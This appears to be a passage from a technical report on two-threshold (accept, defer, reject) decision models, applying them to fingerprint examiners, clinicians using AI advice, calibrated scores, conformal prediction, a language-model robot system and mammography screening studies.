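### A model fitted to fingerprint examiners

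Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted the two-criterion model to Ulery and colleagues' accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, x is how similar two prints look to the examiner. Thompson set the average x for prints from different fingers at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting average for prints from the same finger was 3.52, with a standard deviation of 1.54. Examiners reported an exclusion when x was below 1.21 and an identification when it was above 2.97. These values imply the following responses.

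| | Exclusion | Inconclusive | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| Different fingers | 89% | 11% | 0.15% |

The examiners guarded much more carefully against false identifications than against false exclusions. Examiners' errors on palm prints follow the same pattern. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test of 226 examiners in which the false identification rate was 0.7% and the false exclusion rate was 9.5%.

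The close fit is not evidence that the model is right. Each row of the table has two free rates, because the third follows from the other two. Thompson estimated four values from four free rates, so the model would fit almost any results exactly. Testing the model requires data from more conditions, such as the same task with and without advice.

The fit is still useful for working out what happens when the criteria change. At the fitted criterion of 2.97, Thompson puts the likelihood ratio of an identification at about 500. Lowering the criterion to 2.75 roughly halves the ratio, and lowering it to 2 reduces the ratio to 38.7. An examiner might lower the criterion after hearing that the suspect has confessed. This could make the examiner right more often, since a confession makes a match more probable. But a court that hears about both the confession and the identification then counts the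 confession twice. A court would likewise count an AI's verdict on the prints twice if it heard both the verdict and an identification that the AI had influenced.

Thompson also simulated a simple court that relies on an eyewitness and a fingerprint examiner and treats a false conviction as far worse than a false acquittal. When half the suspects were guilty, the best criteria were 1.25 and 3.00, very close to the fitted ones. The best criteria were lower when more of the suspects were guilty. The simulation always kept the two criteria 1.75 apart, so it cannot show whether examiners should report more or fewer inconclusive results.

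Criteria also differ between examiners. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (*Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, 2025) gave 56 US examiners 14 borderline pairs of prints. They then revealed two further prints in 13 steps each and asked for a conclusion at every step. The step at which an examiner first reports an identification shows how much matching detail that examiner needs. Examiners who were under more stress or had a stronger need for closure (a desire for certainty and finality) made more identifications.

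Aggadi and colleagues interpret more identifications as a sign of a lower threshold, but an examiner who was better at seeing matches would also have made more identifications. In each of the 14 pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and the researchers expected most examiners to identify the other two prints once they were fully visible. Pairs from different fingers would have separated the two explanations, because a lower threshold, unlike better sensitivity, produces more false identifications.

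### The dispute over inconclusives

The vision scientist Thomas Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, argues that the inconclusive option makes examiners look better than they are, because they decline the comparisons they find hard and do well on the rest. In his illustration, the error rate more than doubles when the declined comparisons are included. A court also cannot see where an examiner has placed the two criteria.

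Albright proposes that examiners always choose between identification and exclusion, and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Tests on prints of known origin would show how often each examiner is right at each level of confidence. A court could use the results to interpret the same examiner's confidence in a real case.

Biedermann and colleagues argue that an inconclusive can be better than either an identification or an exclusion. To find its value, they ask an examiner to compare a guaranteed inconclusive with a gamble that leads to either a correct identification or a false one. Suppose the examiner would take the gamble only if the chance of a false identification was 1% or less. On a scale where a false identification scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, an inconclusive is then worth 0.99. If a false exclusion is equally bad, the examiner should report an identification only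 when at least 99% sure of a match, and an exclusion only when at least 99% sure of a non-match. A forced choice would be best in every case only if an inconclusive were worth no more than 0.5, which means the examiner would be willing to swap it for a gamble with an even chance of a false identification.

Data in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) support part of each argument. Forty-four fingerprint experts each judged 24 very difficult pairs on a scale from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same"), with no inconclusive option. The researchers then relabelled the two least confident ratings, 6 and 7, as inconclusive, which affected 147 of the 1,056 judgements. The experts' accuracy was 82.7% with their original answers, 85.7% with the 147 left out, and 73.8% with the 147 counted as failures.

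The published counts also show that 94 of the 147 original answers (64%) were right, so Albright is correct that declined comparisons contain information. But nobody should report an identification when only 64% sure, unless a false identification is hardly worse than an inconclusive result. Forced choices are a good way to test examiners, but not necessarily to report results to a court.

Researchers can also measure how well examiners discriminate even when "inconclusive" is an allowed answer. The experts' forced answers give a d′ of 1.9, compared with 0.5 for a group of novices. The two-criterion model, which uses every answer and treats "different", "inconclusive" and "same" as three points on one scale, gives an expert d′ of 1.7 at the lower criterion and 1.9 at the upper one. Leaving out the inconclusive answers inflates the experts' d′ to 2.2.

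This solution assumes that examiners answer "inconclusive" when the evidence is of middling strength. Robson and colleagues object that judging whether two prints match is separate from judging whether there is enough detail to say so. An examiner may think that a badly smudged print probably matches, but still call it inconclusive. Robson and colleagues recommend requiring examiners to say whether the prints match, and asking them separately whether the evidence is sufficient. Researchers studying AI advice could ask doctors the same two kinds of question.

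Asking both questions does not show how bad an inconclusive answer is compared with an error. Robson and colleagues describe a handwriting study in which professionals were right on 73% of samples, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%, while novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and inconclusive on 8%. The professionals did better only if an inconclusive answer is less than about half as bad as an error.

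### From criteria to α and β

The criteria are cut-offs on evidence, whereas α and β are cut-offs on belief. Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose that x has a standard deviation of 1 in both yes and no cases, with an average of d′/2 in yes cases and −d′/2 in no cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for any x is then simply d′x. If the advice is independent of x once the truth is fixed, the person's belief after seeing both is

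log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the advice + d′x.

The person should accept when these log odds reach log(α/(1 − α)). Solving for x gives

upper criterion = [log(α/(1 − α)) − log prior odds − log likelihood ratio of the advice] / d′.

The lower criterion has the same formula with β in place of α. The advice appears in both formulas in the same way, so it moves both criteria by the same amount. It cancels out of the distance between them, which is

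[log(α/(1 − α)) − log(β/(1 − β))] / d′.

For a doctor with a d′ of 2, a belief of 10% before looking at the film, and the earlier thresholds of 5% and 75%, the criteria without advice are −0.37 and 1.65. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 lowers both by log(9)/2, or 1.10, to −1.47 and 0.55. An unmarked film, with a ratio of 1/9, raises both by 1.10. The distance between the two criteria is 2.02 in all three cases.

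The same reasoning can turn the fingerprint criteria into thresholds, but the standard deviations are unequal, so the calculation needs the full likelihood ratio instead of d′x. The similarity at the identification criterion is about 50 times as probable for the same finger as for different fingers, and at the exclusion criterion the ratio is 0.44. For an examiner who starts from even odds, these ratios give an α of 98% and a β of 30%. If an inconclusive is equally bad whatever the truth, these thresholds imply that a false exclusion is about 6% as bad as a false identification. The 6% figure depends heavily on the assumed starting odds, which the examiners never stated.

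### The equal-shift test

According to the formulas, advice that changes only a person's belief should move both criteria equally, which an experiment could test. The table shows how often the doctor in the example would choose each action.

| Advice | Patient | Reject | Defer | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Sick | 8% | 66% | 26% |
| No AI | Healthy | 73% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Flag | Sick | 1% | 32% | 67% |
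| Flag | Healthy | 32% | 62% | 6% |
| Unmarked film | Sick | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Unmarked film | Healthy | 96% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

A flag halves deferral for sick patients and more than doubles it for healthy ones, even though the doctor's thresholds stay the same. Researchers can therefore learn little about thresholds from a rise or fall in deferrals unless they also know whether each patient is sick.

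The table has 12 free rates, two in each of its six rows. The pure-shift model fits these rates with five parameters: d′, the two criteria without AI, one shift for flags and one for unmarked films. A model with free criteria uses seven, d′ and a separate pair of criteria for each of the three advice conditions. Researchers can fit both models and compare their log likelihoods, which measure how well each fits the data. With many independent responses, they can reject the equal-shift prediction at the usual 5% level if the two extra parameters raise the log likelihood by more than about 3.

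The free-criteria model has seven parameters, five fewer than the number of rates it has to fit, so it can also fail. If it does, one possible reason is that advice changed how closely people examined the cases. Letting d′ differ between the three conditions would test this, and would bring the total to nine parameters.

A stricter version is possible if participants know how accurate the AI is. Bayes' rule then determines the sizes of the shifts, so only d′ and the two starting criteria need estimating. Equal shifts smaller than 1.10 would suggest that people gave the advice too little weight.

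Suppose instead that a flag also makes doctors fear blame for a missed disease, which lowers β to 2.5%, as in the earlier example. The lower criterion then moves further than the upper one, and the distance between them grows from 2.02 to 2.38. Doctors would reject only 20% of flagged healthy patients instead of 32%. The test can detect this kind of threshold change.

Researchers cannot detect every threshold change from choices alone. Suppose a flag makes all harm to a sick patient feel twice as bad, including the harm from waiting for a scan. This lowers α to 60% and β to 2.6%, and both criteria fall by 0.35. The doctor would make the same choices as one whose thresholds had stayed the same but who took the flag as twice as strong evidence of illness. To tell the two doctors apart, researchers would have to ask them what they believe.

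### What can break the test

*Correlated errors.* Suppose the AI shows a score as informative as the doctor's own reading, and the errors in the two have a correlation of 0.5. The score then already contains part of what the film shows, so the doctor should give the film less weight, multiplying x by 1.33 instead of 2 in the formula. A doctor who allows for this should have criteria 3.03 apart on the original scale, and so would fail the equal-shift test. A doctor who ignores the correlation would keep them 2.02 apart and pass. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing at random which yes cases and which no cases get wrong advice, though the AI's mistakes would then be less realistic.

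*Unequal variances.* If x varies more in yes cases than in no cases, the log likelihood ratio is no longer linear in x, and the same advice moves the two criteria by different amounts. In the model fitted to the fingerprint examiners, advice with a likelihood ratio of 9 should lower the identification criterion by 0.74 and the exclusion criterion by 1.20. The distance between them would grow from 1.76 to 2.22 even though α and β stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to estimate both variances and test whether the two criteria shift equally in log odds rather than in x.

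*Differences between people.* Suppose half the doctors in the example ignore a flag and the other half respond to it perfectly. Every doctor's criteria are 2.02 apart. If researchers fit one model to all the answers combined, the criteria appear about 1.77 apart, and d′ appears to fall from 2 to about 1.76. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the flag had changed the distance between doctors' criteria and made them worse at reading films. Fitting each person separately avoids this but needs many cases per person. A hierarchical model, which estimates individuals and the group together, needs fewer.

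The same person may judge the same case differently on different occasions. Thompson cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusion about 10% of the time. If a person's criteria vary from case to case, the model's estimate of that person's sensitivity will be too low.

### An experiment that could separate belief from thresholds

Each earlier experiment lacks something required for this analysis. The film questions let people withhold an answer but not accept or reject a case. The X-ray survey offered all three options, but only before people saw the AI's output, and every output was correct.

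A better experiment would offer the same three options before and after the advice, on cases where the researchers know the correct answer. Participants could lose 100 points for a miss, 20 for a false alarm and 5 for deferring, with deferred cases always decided correctly. These payoffs make the best thresholds 5% and 75%. A second group could lose 10 points for deferring, which would change the best thresholds to 10% and 50%. At a d′ of 2, the distance between the criteria should then be 1.10 instead of 2.02. If the distance hardly differed between the groups, the fitted criteria would not reflect losses in the way the theory requires.

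Participants would state the probability of a "yes" before each choice. Researchers could then find the stated probabilities at which each person switches from rejecting to deferring and from deferring to accepting, and check whether these match the thresholds implied by the fitted criteria. Stating a probability may alter the choice, so some participants should skip this step.

The advice should be wrong on some yes cases and some no cases, and participants should know how often it is wrong. A group without AI would also answer twice, as in the abstention experiment proposed earlier. Cases should be equally difficult for every kind of advice. In simulations by Robson and colleagues, a training course with no effect often seemed to work when just three of the 24 test cases after it were especially easy. Randomly assigning cases for each participant and using as many cases as practical would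 reduce this risk.

### Different criteria behind equal performance

A yes-or-no experiment has already shown that the design of an AI tool can change people's criterion without changing how well they perform. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, analysed answers from 290 people in the UK. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. The researchers had generated the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4, and 70% of those answers were right.

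One group had no AI. Three groups saw the AI's recommendation: one saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, a design the researchers call hypothesis-driven. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but people who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI to say that a theme was present.

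| Type of assistance | Criterion compared with no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Exploration without recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven designs preserve people's own standards of evidence, but the result for the hypothesis-driven group is less clear than that. Its criterion also fell, and differs from the recommendation-only group's by just 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate. The hypothesis-driven group took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the recommendation-only group.

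A lower criterion can be an improvement. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0. The model's baseline was 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations may have moved people closer to the best criterion. The published averages also combine puzzles that had a "yes" recommendation with those that had a "no". Sensible users would lower their criterion after a "yes" and raise it after a "no", so the overall fall could mean that "yes" recommendations had more influence or were more common.

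Benk and Miller also report that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, based on their finding that knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not the criterion. This finding shows that people with more and less knowledge had similar criteria overall. It doesn't show that recommendations shifted their criteria equally, which would require comparing the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge. All the participants were also members of the public, not professionals.

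The experiment has only one criterion, so it can't measure a distance between two. If participants could also have deferred, a fall in both criteria would have been consistent with a change in belief. A fall in the upper criterion alone would have suggested a change in the acceptance threshold, with people accepting cases they would otherwise have deferred.

### Three-way decisions as a model of human thinking

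Supporters of Yao's theory often present it as a model of how people think, as well as a method for computers. They point out that working memory holds only a few items, that lists of three are easy to remember, and that people find it natural to settle the clear cases and set the rest aside. These observations may explain why three categories are convenient, but they do not show that people place the boundaries where expected losses are equal. They are just as consistent with people sorting cases into three piles out of habit.

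Much of the research on three-way decisions does not test models of people's choices. *Three-way decision in machine learning tasks* (Campagner, Milella and colleagues, 2024) systematically reviews applications to four machine learning tasks: learning from imprecise labels or several data sources, handling missing data, and dealing with uncertainty in classification and in clustering (grouping similar items). It also assesses how well the studies reported their methods and whether others could reproduce them.

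In all four tasks, an algorithm does the sorting. If a program sets aside unclear images and makes fewer mistakes on the rest, that is evidence that the method works for software. It does not support the claim about human thinking, because the program could do just as well even if no person had ever made a decision that way. The review covers only machine learning, so the method may have been tested on people elsewhere.

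Koriat and Goldsmith's memory experiments are more relevant, because they suggest that people use something like a threshold and adjust it in response to losses. But the students in those experiments used one threshold instead of two and received no advice.

A convincing test would also compare the two-threshold model with simpler rules, such as deferring whenever the AI disagrees, which is close to what many of the UK cardiologists said they would do. This rule and the model often give the same answer, but they can differ when, for example, software that is right 90% of the time leaves a film unmarked. If a doctor was 99% sure of a disease before seeing the unmarked film, their belief should fall only to 92%. Under the model the doctor should treat immediately, while under the simpler rule they should order a scan. If the doctor instead leaned towards "no disease", with a belief of 40%,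 that belief should fall to about 7%. The doctor should then order a scan under the model, but send the patient home under the simpler rule.

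## Building three-way decisions into decision-support systems

Designers can program the two-threshold model into software that decides the clear cases, or recommends a decision on them, and passes the others on for a test or to a person. A hospital that wanted such a system for chest X-rays would first need a score for each film, like the 1 to 100 score from hChestXR. It would calibrate the score by checking how often past patients with each score had a pneumothorax. It would then set the thresholds for sorting new films, α and β, either from the losses, with the formulas given earlier, or from a limit on errors.

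Once the system is running, the hospital needs to monitor its coverage and the load on reviewers, both of which it can count every day. A small change in coverage can change the load a lot. If the software decides 90% of 200 films a day, radiologists get the other 20, but if coverage slips to 80%, they get 40. Errors in the films the software decides are harder to monitor because nobody routinely checks those films. The hospital would also have to send radiologists a random sample of them.

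### What a miscalibrated score does to the thresholds

If a score is miscalibrated, the software compares α and β with the wrong probabilities. The table shows the effect for the earlier thresholds of 5% and 75%.

| Fault in the score | Software sends home patients whose true chance of disease is | Software treats patients whose true chance of disease is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% or less | 75% or more |
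| Overconfident (reports the square of the true odds) | 19% or less | 63% or more |
| Underconfident (reports the square root of the true odds) | 0.3% or less | 90% or more |
| Calibrated where half the patients were sick, used where one in ten is | 0.6% or less | 25% or more |

Overconfidence shrinks the deferral region from both ends. A patient with a 15% chance of disease goes home, at an expected loss of 15, although a scan would have a loss of 5. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary scans. In the last row, the software treats patients who are three times as likely to be healthy as sick.

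The first two faults are easy to correct if they are the same for every case. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant estimated from past cases. For the overconfident software, this constant would be 2. To correct the last fault, the hospital could divide the odds by 9, or keep the score and move the thresholds to 32% and 96%.

A correction that works in one place may fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at two London screening services, in which the AI's answers did not affect care. The team had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team reset the threshold,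 and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AI had ranked women with cancer above healthy women as accurately as before, so checking only its ranking would not have revealed the problem.

The fault showed in the recall rate within weeks, but missed cancers take much longer to appear. The whole run included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women. If the threshold had drifted the other way and the AI had recalled too few women, the hospital might not have noticed if it watched only for errors.

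Different equipment can have the same effect. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a skin-lesion classifier on images from specialist skin cameras and tested it on smartphone photographs. It still ranked lesions fairly well, but its calibration worsened and it could decide fewer cases reliably.

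### Thresholds from a limit on errors

A hospital that cannot agree on losses can set a limit on errors instead. For example, it might let software clear patients without a scan as long as no more than 1% of those cleared are sick. Showing that a system meets such a limit takes many cases. If there are no errors in n checked cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

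*Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026) studies a rule for deciding which breast lesions need a biopsy. A woman aged 35 or younger can avoid a biopsy if a clinician grades her lesion U2 or U3 on an ultrasound scale that runs to U5, and the software KOIOS DS independently rates it benign. In three-way terms, the rule turns some deferrals into rejections, but it never leads to treatment without a biopsy.

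The researchers applied the rule to past cases from a hospital in Leeds, in which every lesion had been biopsied. Of 151 lesions in women aged 35 or younger, five were cancers. The rule would have avoided biopsy for 87 of the 151 (57.6%). All 87 were benign, so all five cancers would still have been biopsied.

Finding no cancers in 87 spared lesions is still consistent with a cancer rate of up to about 3.4% among such lesions, or 4.2% with the two-sided interval that Sharma and colleagues use. That is no lower than the 3.3% rate among all 151 lesions. The rule almost certainly does better than chance, since 87 lesions picked at random would have included at least one of the five cancers 99% of the time. But showing that fewer than 1% of spared lesions are cancers would take about 300 of them with no cancers. Five cancers are also too few to show what share the rule would catch, since the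 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%.

The savings are clearer, and would be about £1,000 per avoided biopsy. Most of the change would come from sparing 67 lesions that clinicians had graded U3, which the hospital currently biopsies even in women under 25.

### A learned "insufficient evidence" class

Besides setting thresholds on a score, designers can produce the third outcome by training a model to recognise cases that nobody could decide from the available evidence. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model on about 419,000 pairs of statements. The right answer was "yes" if the first statement supported the second, "no" if the first contradicted the second, and "TBD" if it did neither. For instance, a manager's approval of one new project does not establish that the manager approved all of them,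 so the right answer is "TBD".

The model answered 82.6% of 44,597 test pairs correctly. It did worst on the 14,064 pairs with insufficient evidence, giving a definite answer to 2,872 of them (20%). Its average confidence in the wrong "yes" answers to these pairs was 74%, so a modest confidence threshold would have missed many of them.

Chandrasekaran compares the three-answer model with a version that had to answer "yes" or "no". The three-answer model scored 0.83 and the forced version 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance across the three answers. This comparison is little evidence for the value of a learned third class, because the forced version could not give the third answer and so scored zero on it. A fairer comparison would be with a yes-or-no model that withholds its answer when its confidence is low. Chandrasekaran tests confidence thresholds only on the three-answer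 model, where withholding low-confidence answers improved performance on the rest.

A learned class also does not account for losses. The same evidence may be enough to pay a £50 insurance claim but not a £50,000 one. An insurer would still need thresholds on the model's probabilities, so the two methods work better together.

### Learning to defer

A low score marks a case as uncertain for the software, but a person may find it just as hard. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for this by training software to predict whether it or a person will do better on each case. This report classes it as a form of AI abstention, despite its name, because the software, not the person, passes the case on.

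Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, set out the loss that the training minimises. For each case it is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's error + γ),

where s is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if it does not, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and passing a film to the radiologist adds a loss of γ = 0.05. On a blurred film, the software and the radiologist are each right 60% of the time, so passing it to the radiologist raises the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.45. On a sharper film with an unusual feature, the software is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 95%, so passing it to the radiologist halves the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.10. A confidence threshold would send the blurred film to the radiologist before the sharper one.

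This advantage requires data that few organisations have. Leitão and colleagues point out that training needs a human answer for every case, but in fraud detection, for example, people may review only the hardest 5% of purchases. The method also ignores how many cases people can handle, unlike the referral index described earlier, which was designed to include this. Because the model concentrates on the cases it keeps, it may become useless on the others, and then it can't advise the person who receives them or take over when reviewers are away.

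### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a limit on errors into a procedure. Suppose that in 90% of past cases the software gave the true answer a probability of at least 20%. For each new case, it then returns every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If the new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, the set of answers will contain the true one about 90% of the time. (The full method adds a small correction for the number of past cases.)

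For a yes-or-no question, the system can treat a set with one answer as a decision and pass the case on if the set contains both. In the example, it would pass on cases with a probability of "yes" between 20% and 80%. This again gives a pair of thresholds, but they come from the error limit rather than from losses. *Three-way decision and conformal prediction* (Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for converting each approach into the other, and the conditions under which they are equivalent. The conversion gives three-way classifiers a bound on their errors and lets designers include losses in conformal classifiers.

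The guarantee is easy to misread because it limits the error rate across all cases, not just the decided ones. Suppose the software returns both answers for 60 of 100 cases and a single answer for the other 40. Returning both answers always counts as correct, so all ten errors the guarantee permits can fall among the 40 decided cases. A hospital that expected a 10% error rate among decisions could get 25%.

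### CATWAY: thresholds on a language model's confidence

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies cost-based thresholds to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask a question or refuse. These three responses correspond to accepting, deferring and rejecting, though here software chooses among them. Derner chose the following losses.

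| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the usual formulas give an α of 18/19, or 95%, and a β of 40%. With all four possibilities, comparing the expected losses shows that the robot should execute only if

P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe).

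Suppose the probabilities are 90%, 6%, 2% and 2%, in the table's order. The right side is 0.70, so the robot executes. If two percentage points move from "clear" to "unsafe", the right side rises to 1.06 and the robot asks. If an operator changes the losses, the thresholds change immediately and the probabilities don't need refitting.

Estimating the probabilities is the hard part. One option is to have the language model classify an instruction ten times and count the votes, but the votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. Calibration then amounts to choosing what probability to assign to a unanimous vote. Ten votes of "clear" translated into a probability of 90% for one model, so the robot executed the instruction, but only 86% for another, so the robot asked about every such instruction. With two of the six model set-ups, a system that relied on votes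 never executed a clear instruction.

CATWAY avoids this by combining the ten votes with the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner fitted the combination to 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for all the tests. The tests used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. They covered more household instructions, two new robot settings and an outside benchmark, TRUST-NAV. The table gives the average loss per instruction.

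| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Votes with cost-based thresholds | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Votes with a conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model to choose, with the losses stated | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Asking the model to choose | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, but the prompt that stated the losses led to only four unsafe executions in 852 first decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. Because it was more cautious, CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It also needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

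The results support combining several confidence signals more strongly than they support cost-based thresholds. Outside the household setting, CATWAY did not differ significantly from the conformal rule. Derner defined the 120 candidate versions and the rule for choosing among them after seeing test results, although the choice itself used only the calibration data. The tests scored written decisions and used scripted replies to the robot's questions, so they do not show how operators would react to a robot that asks so often.

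### Showing people fewer bands

When a person makes the final decision, designers must also choose how much of the score to show. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people decide better when the score is coarsened, or replaced with a few bands. Calibrated coarsening places the boundaries between bands where theory predicts the best decisions.

In a randomised experiment, 149 US loan specialists each judged 50 real applications, ten in each of five conditions. They earned ten cents for every correct approval or denial. An AI had scored each applicant's chance of repaying on time. The specialists saw no AI output in one condition and the full score in another. In the other three, they saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70, one per condition.

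| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a cut-off of 50 would work best, because with equal rewards, approval becomes the better choice at that score for someone with no other information. The cut-off worked because specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Someone who saw a score of 55 might still deny the loan. A message that the score was above 50 covered everything up to 100, so it was stronger evidence on average, and specialists were more likely to follow it. They also decided about 7% faster than when they saw the full score.

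Hiding the score did little harm here because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not. Following the AI every time would have led to the correct decision in 82% of cases. A doctor who has examined the patient has extra information, and can combine it more accurately with an exact score, such as 55 or 95, than with "above 50". Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking experiment by other researchers in which coarsening did not help.

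The specialists could not defer. A single cut-off would work badly for a three-way choice. If the thresholds were 5% and 75%, a cut-off at 50% would give the same message for a patient at 51%, who needs a scan, and one at 99%, who needs treatment. Three bands divided at those thresholds would match the three actions. Automated underwriting systems for US mortgages already use similar bands, with labels such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

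### Choosing who sees what, and when

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of dividing a decision between people and an AI, using data from four studies in which clinicians read knee MRIs, heart tracings (ECGs), spine X-rays or endoscopy videos. The last row of the table is the hybrid confirmation tree, which the paper calls displacement.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
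|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the AI's answer with the case | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Person judges first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person breaks ties between person and AI | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The tie-breaking arrangement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, though its lead on the X-rays was not significant. But only two studies included the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's answer from the start, and the two arrangements were each more accurate in one of them. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking from recorded readings, so no second person knowingly settled a dispute.

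A second person is little use when people judge poorly alone. In the ECG study, participants working alone were right only 54% of the time, so sending a dispute to another participant was close to tossing a coin. Participants who saw the AI's answer from the start did much better than those who had to judge first. Asking for a first judgement helps researchers measure reliance on the AI, but it may make people stick to a poor answer.

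Accuracy also has to be weighed against work. In the MRI study, the first person and the AI agreed on 68% of cases, so tie-breaking would take 132 human judgements per 100 cases. Showing the AI's answer takes 100 judgements, but tie-breaking would avoid three more errors. The extra work is worthwhile if an error is more than about 11 times as bad as having to make one more judgement.

### Three outputs in German breast screening

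The PRAIM study tested three-output software in routine care. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious mammogram unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no prediction for the remaining mammograms, about four in ten.

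Two radiologists read every mammogram, whatever the software's output, and each could choose whether to use the software. At least one of the two used it for 260,739 women. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

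Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 204 turned out to have cancer. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. The study was also observational. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the software, and used it more often on mammograms that it tagged as normal. The adjustment allowed for this, but may not have removed every difference that a randomised trial would have.

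The normal tags saved radiologists time. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for those with no prediction. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody read the tagged mammograms, cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would be 15.0% lower.

That estimate counts only cancers that screening found. If a tag made radiologists less careful, the cancers they overlooked would appear later, when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening. In the raw counts, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the software tagged as normal when at least one of them used it, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. These rates are based on only 45 cancers and may reflect which cases radiologists chose to read with the software. Radiologists who used it also recalled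 slightly more of these women, which is some evidence that they had not stopped looking.

### When people respond to the system

Designers often choose thresholds by measuring how accurate the AI is and assuming that people will decide the remaining cases as they did before. Suppose the AI decides 700 of 1,000 cases with 14 errors and passes the other 300 to reviewers. On those 300, the reviewers are right 90% of the time and the AI 75%, with independent errors. If the reviewers worked as before, they would make 30 errors, for a total of 44. But if they see which answer the AI favors and switch to it in half of the cases where they disagree, they make about 53 errors, for a total of about 67, even though the AI is as accurate as the designers measured.

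The loan experiment is direct evidence that people's responses to the AI matter. Specialists who saw the AI's output all used the same AI, but their accuracy ranged from 67% to 74% depending on how the output was displayed. A test of the AI alone would have given 82% for every display.

People may also change the information that goes into a system. In the biopsy study, the software's rating came after the clinician's grade, and the hospital did not use the rule to withhold biopsies. Once the rule was in use, a clinician who knew that a U4 guaranteed a biopsy and a U3 might avoid one could start to grade borderline lesions differently. The finding of no cancers among 87 lesions would then no longer describe how the rule performs in practice.

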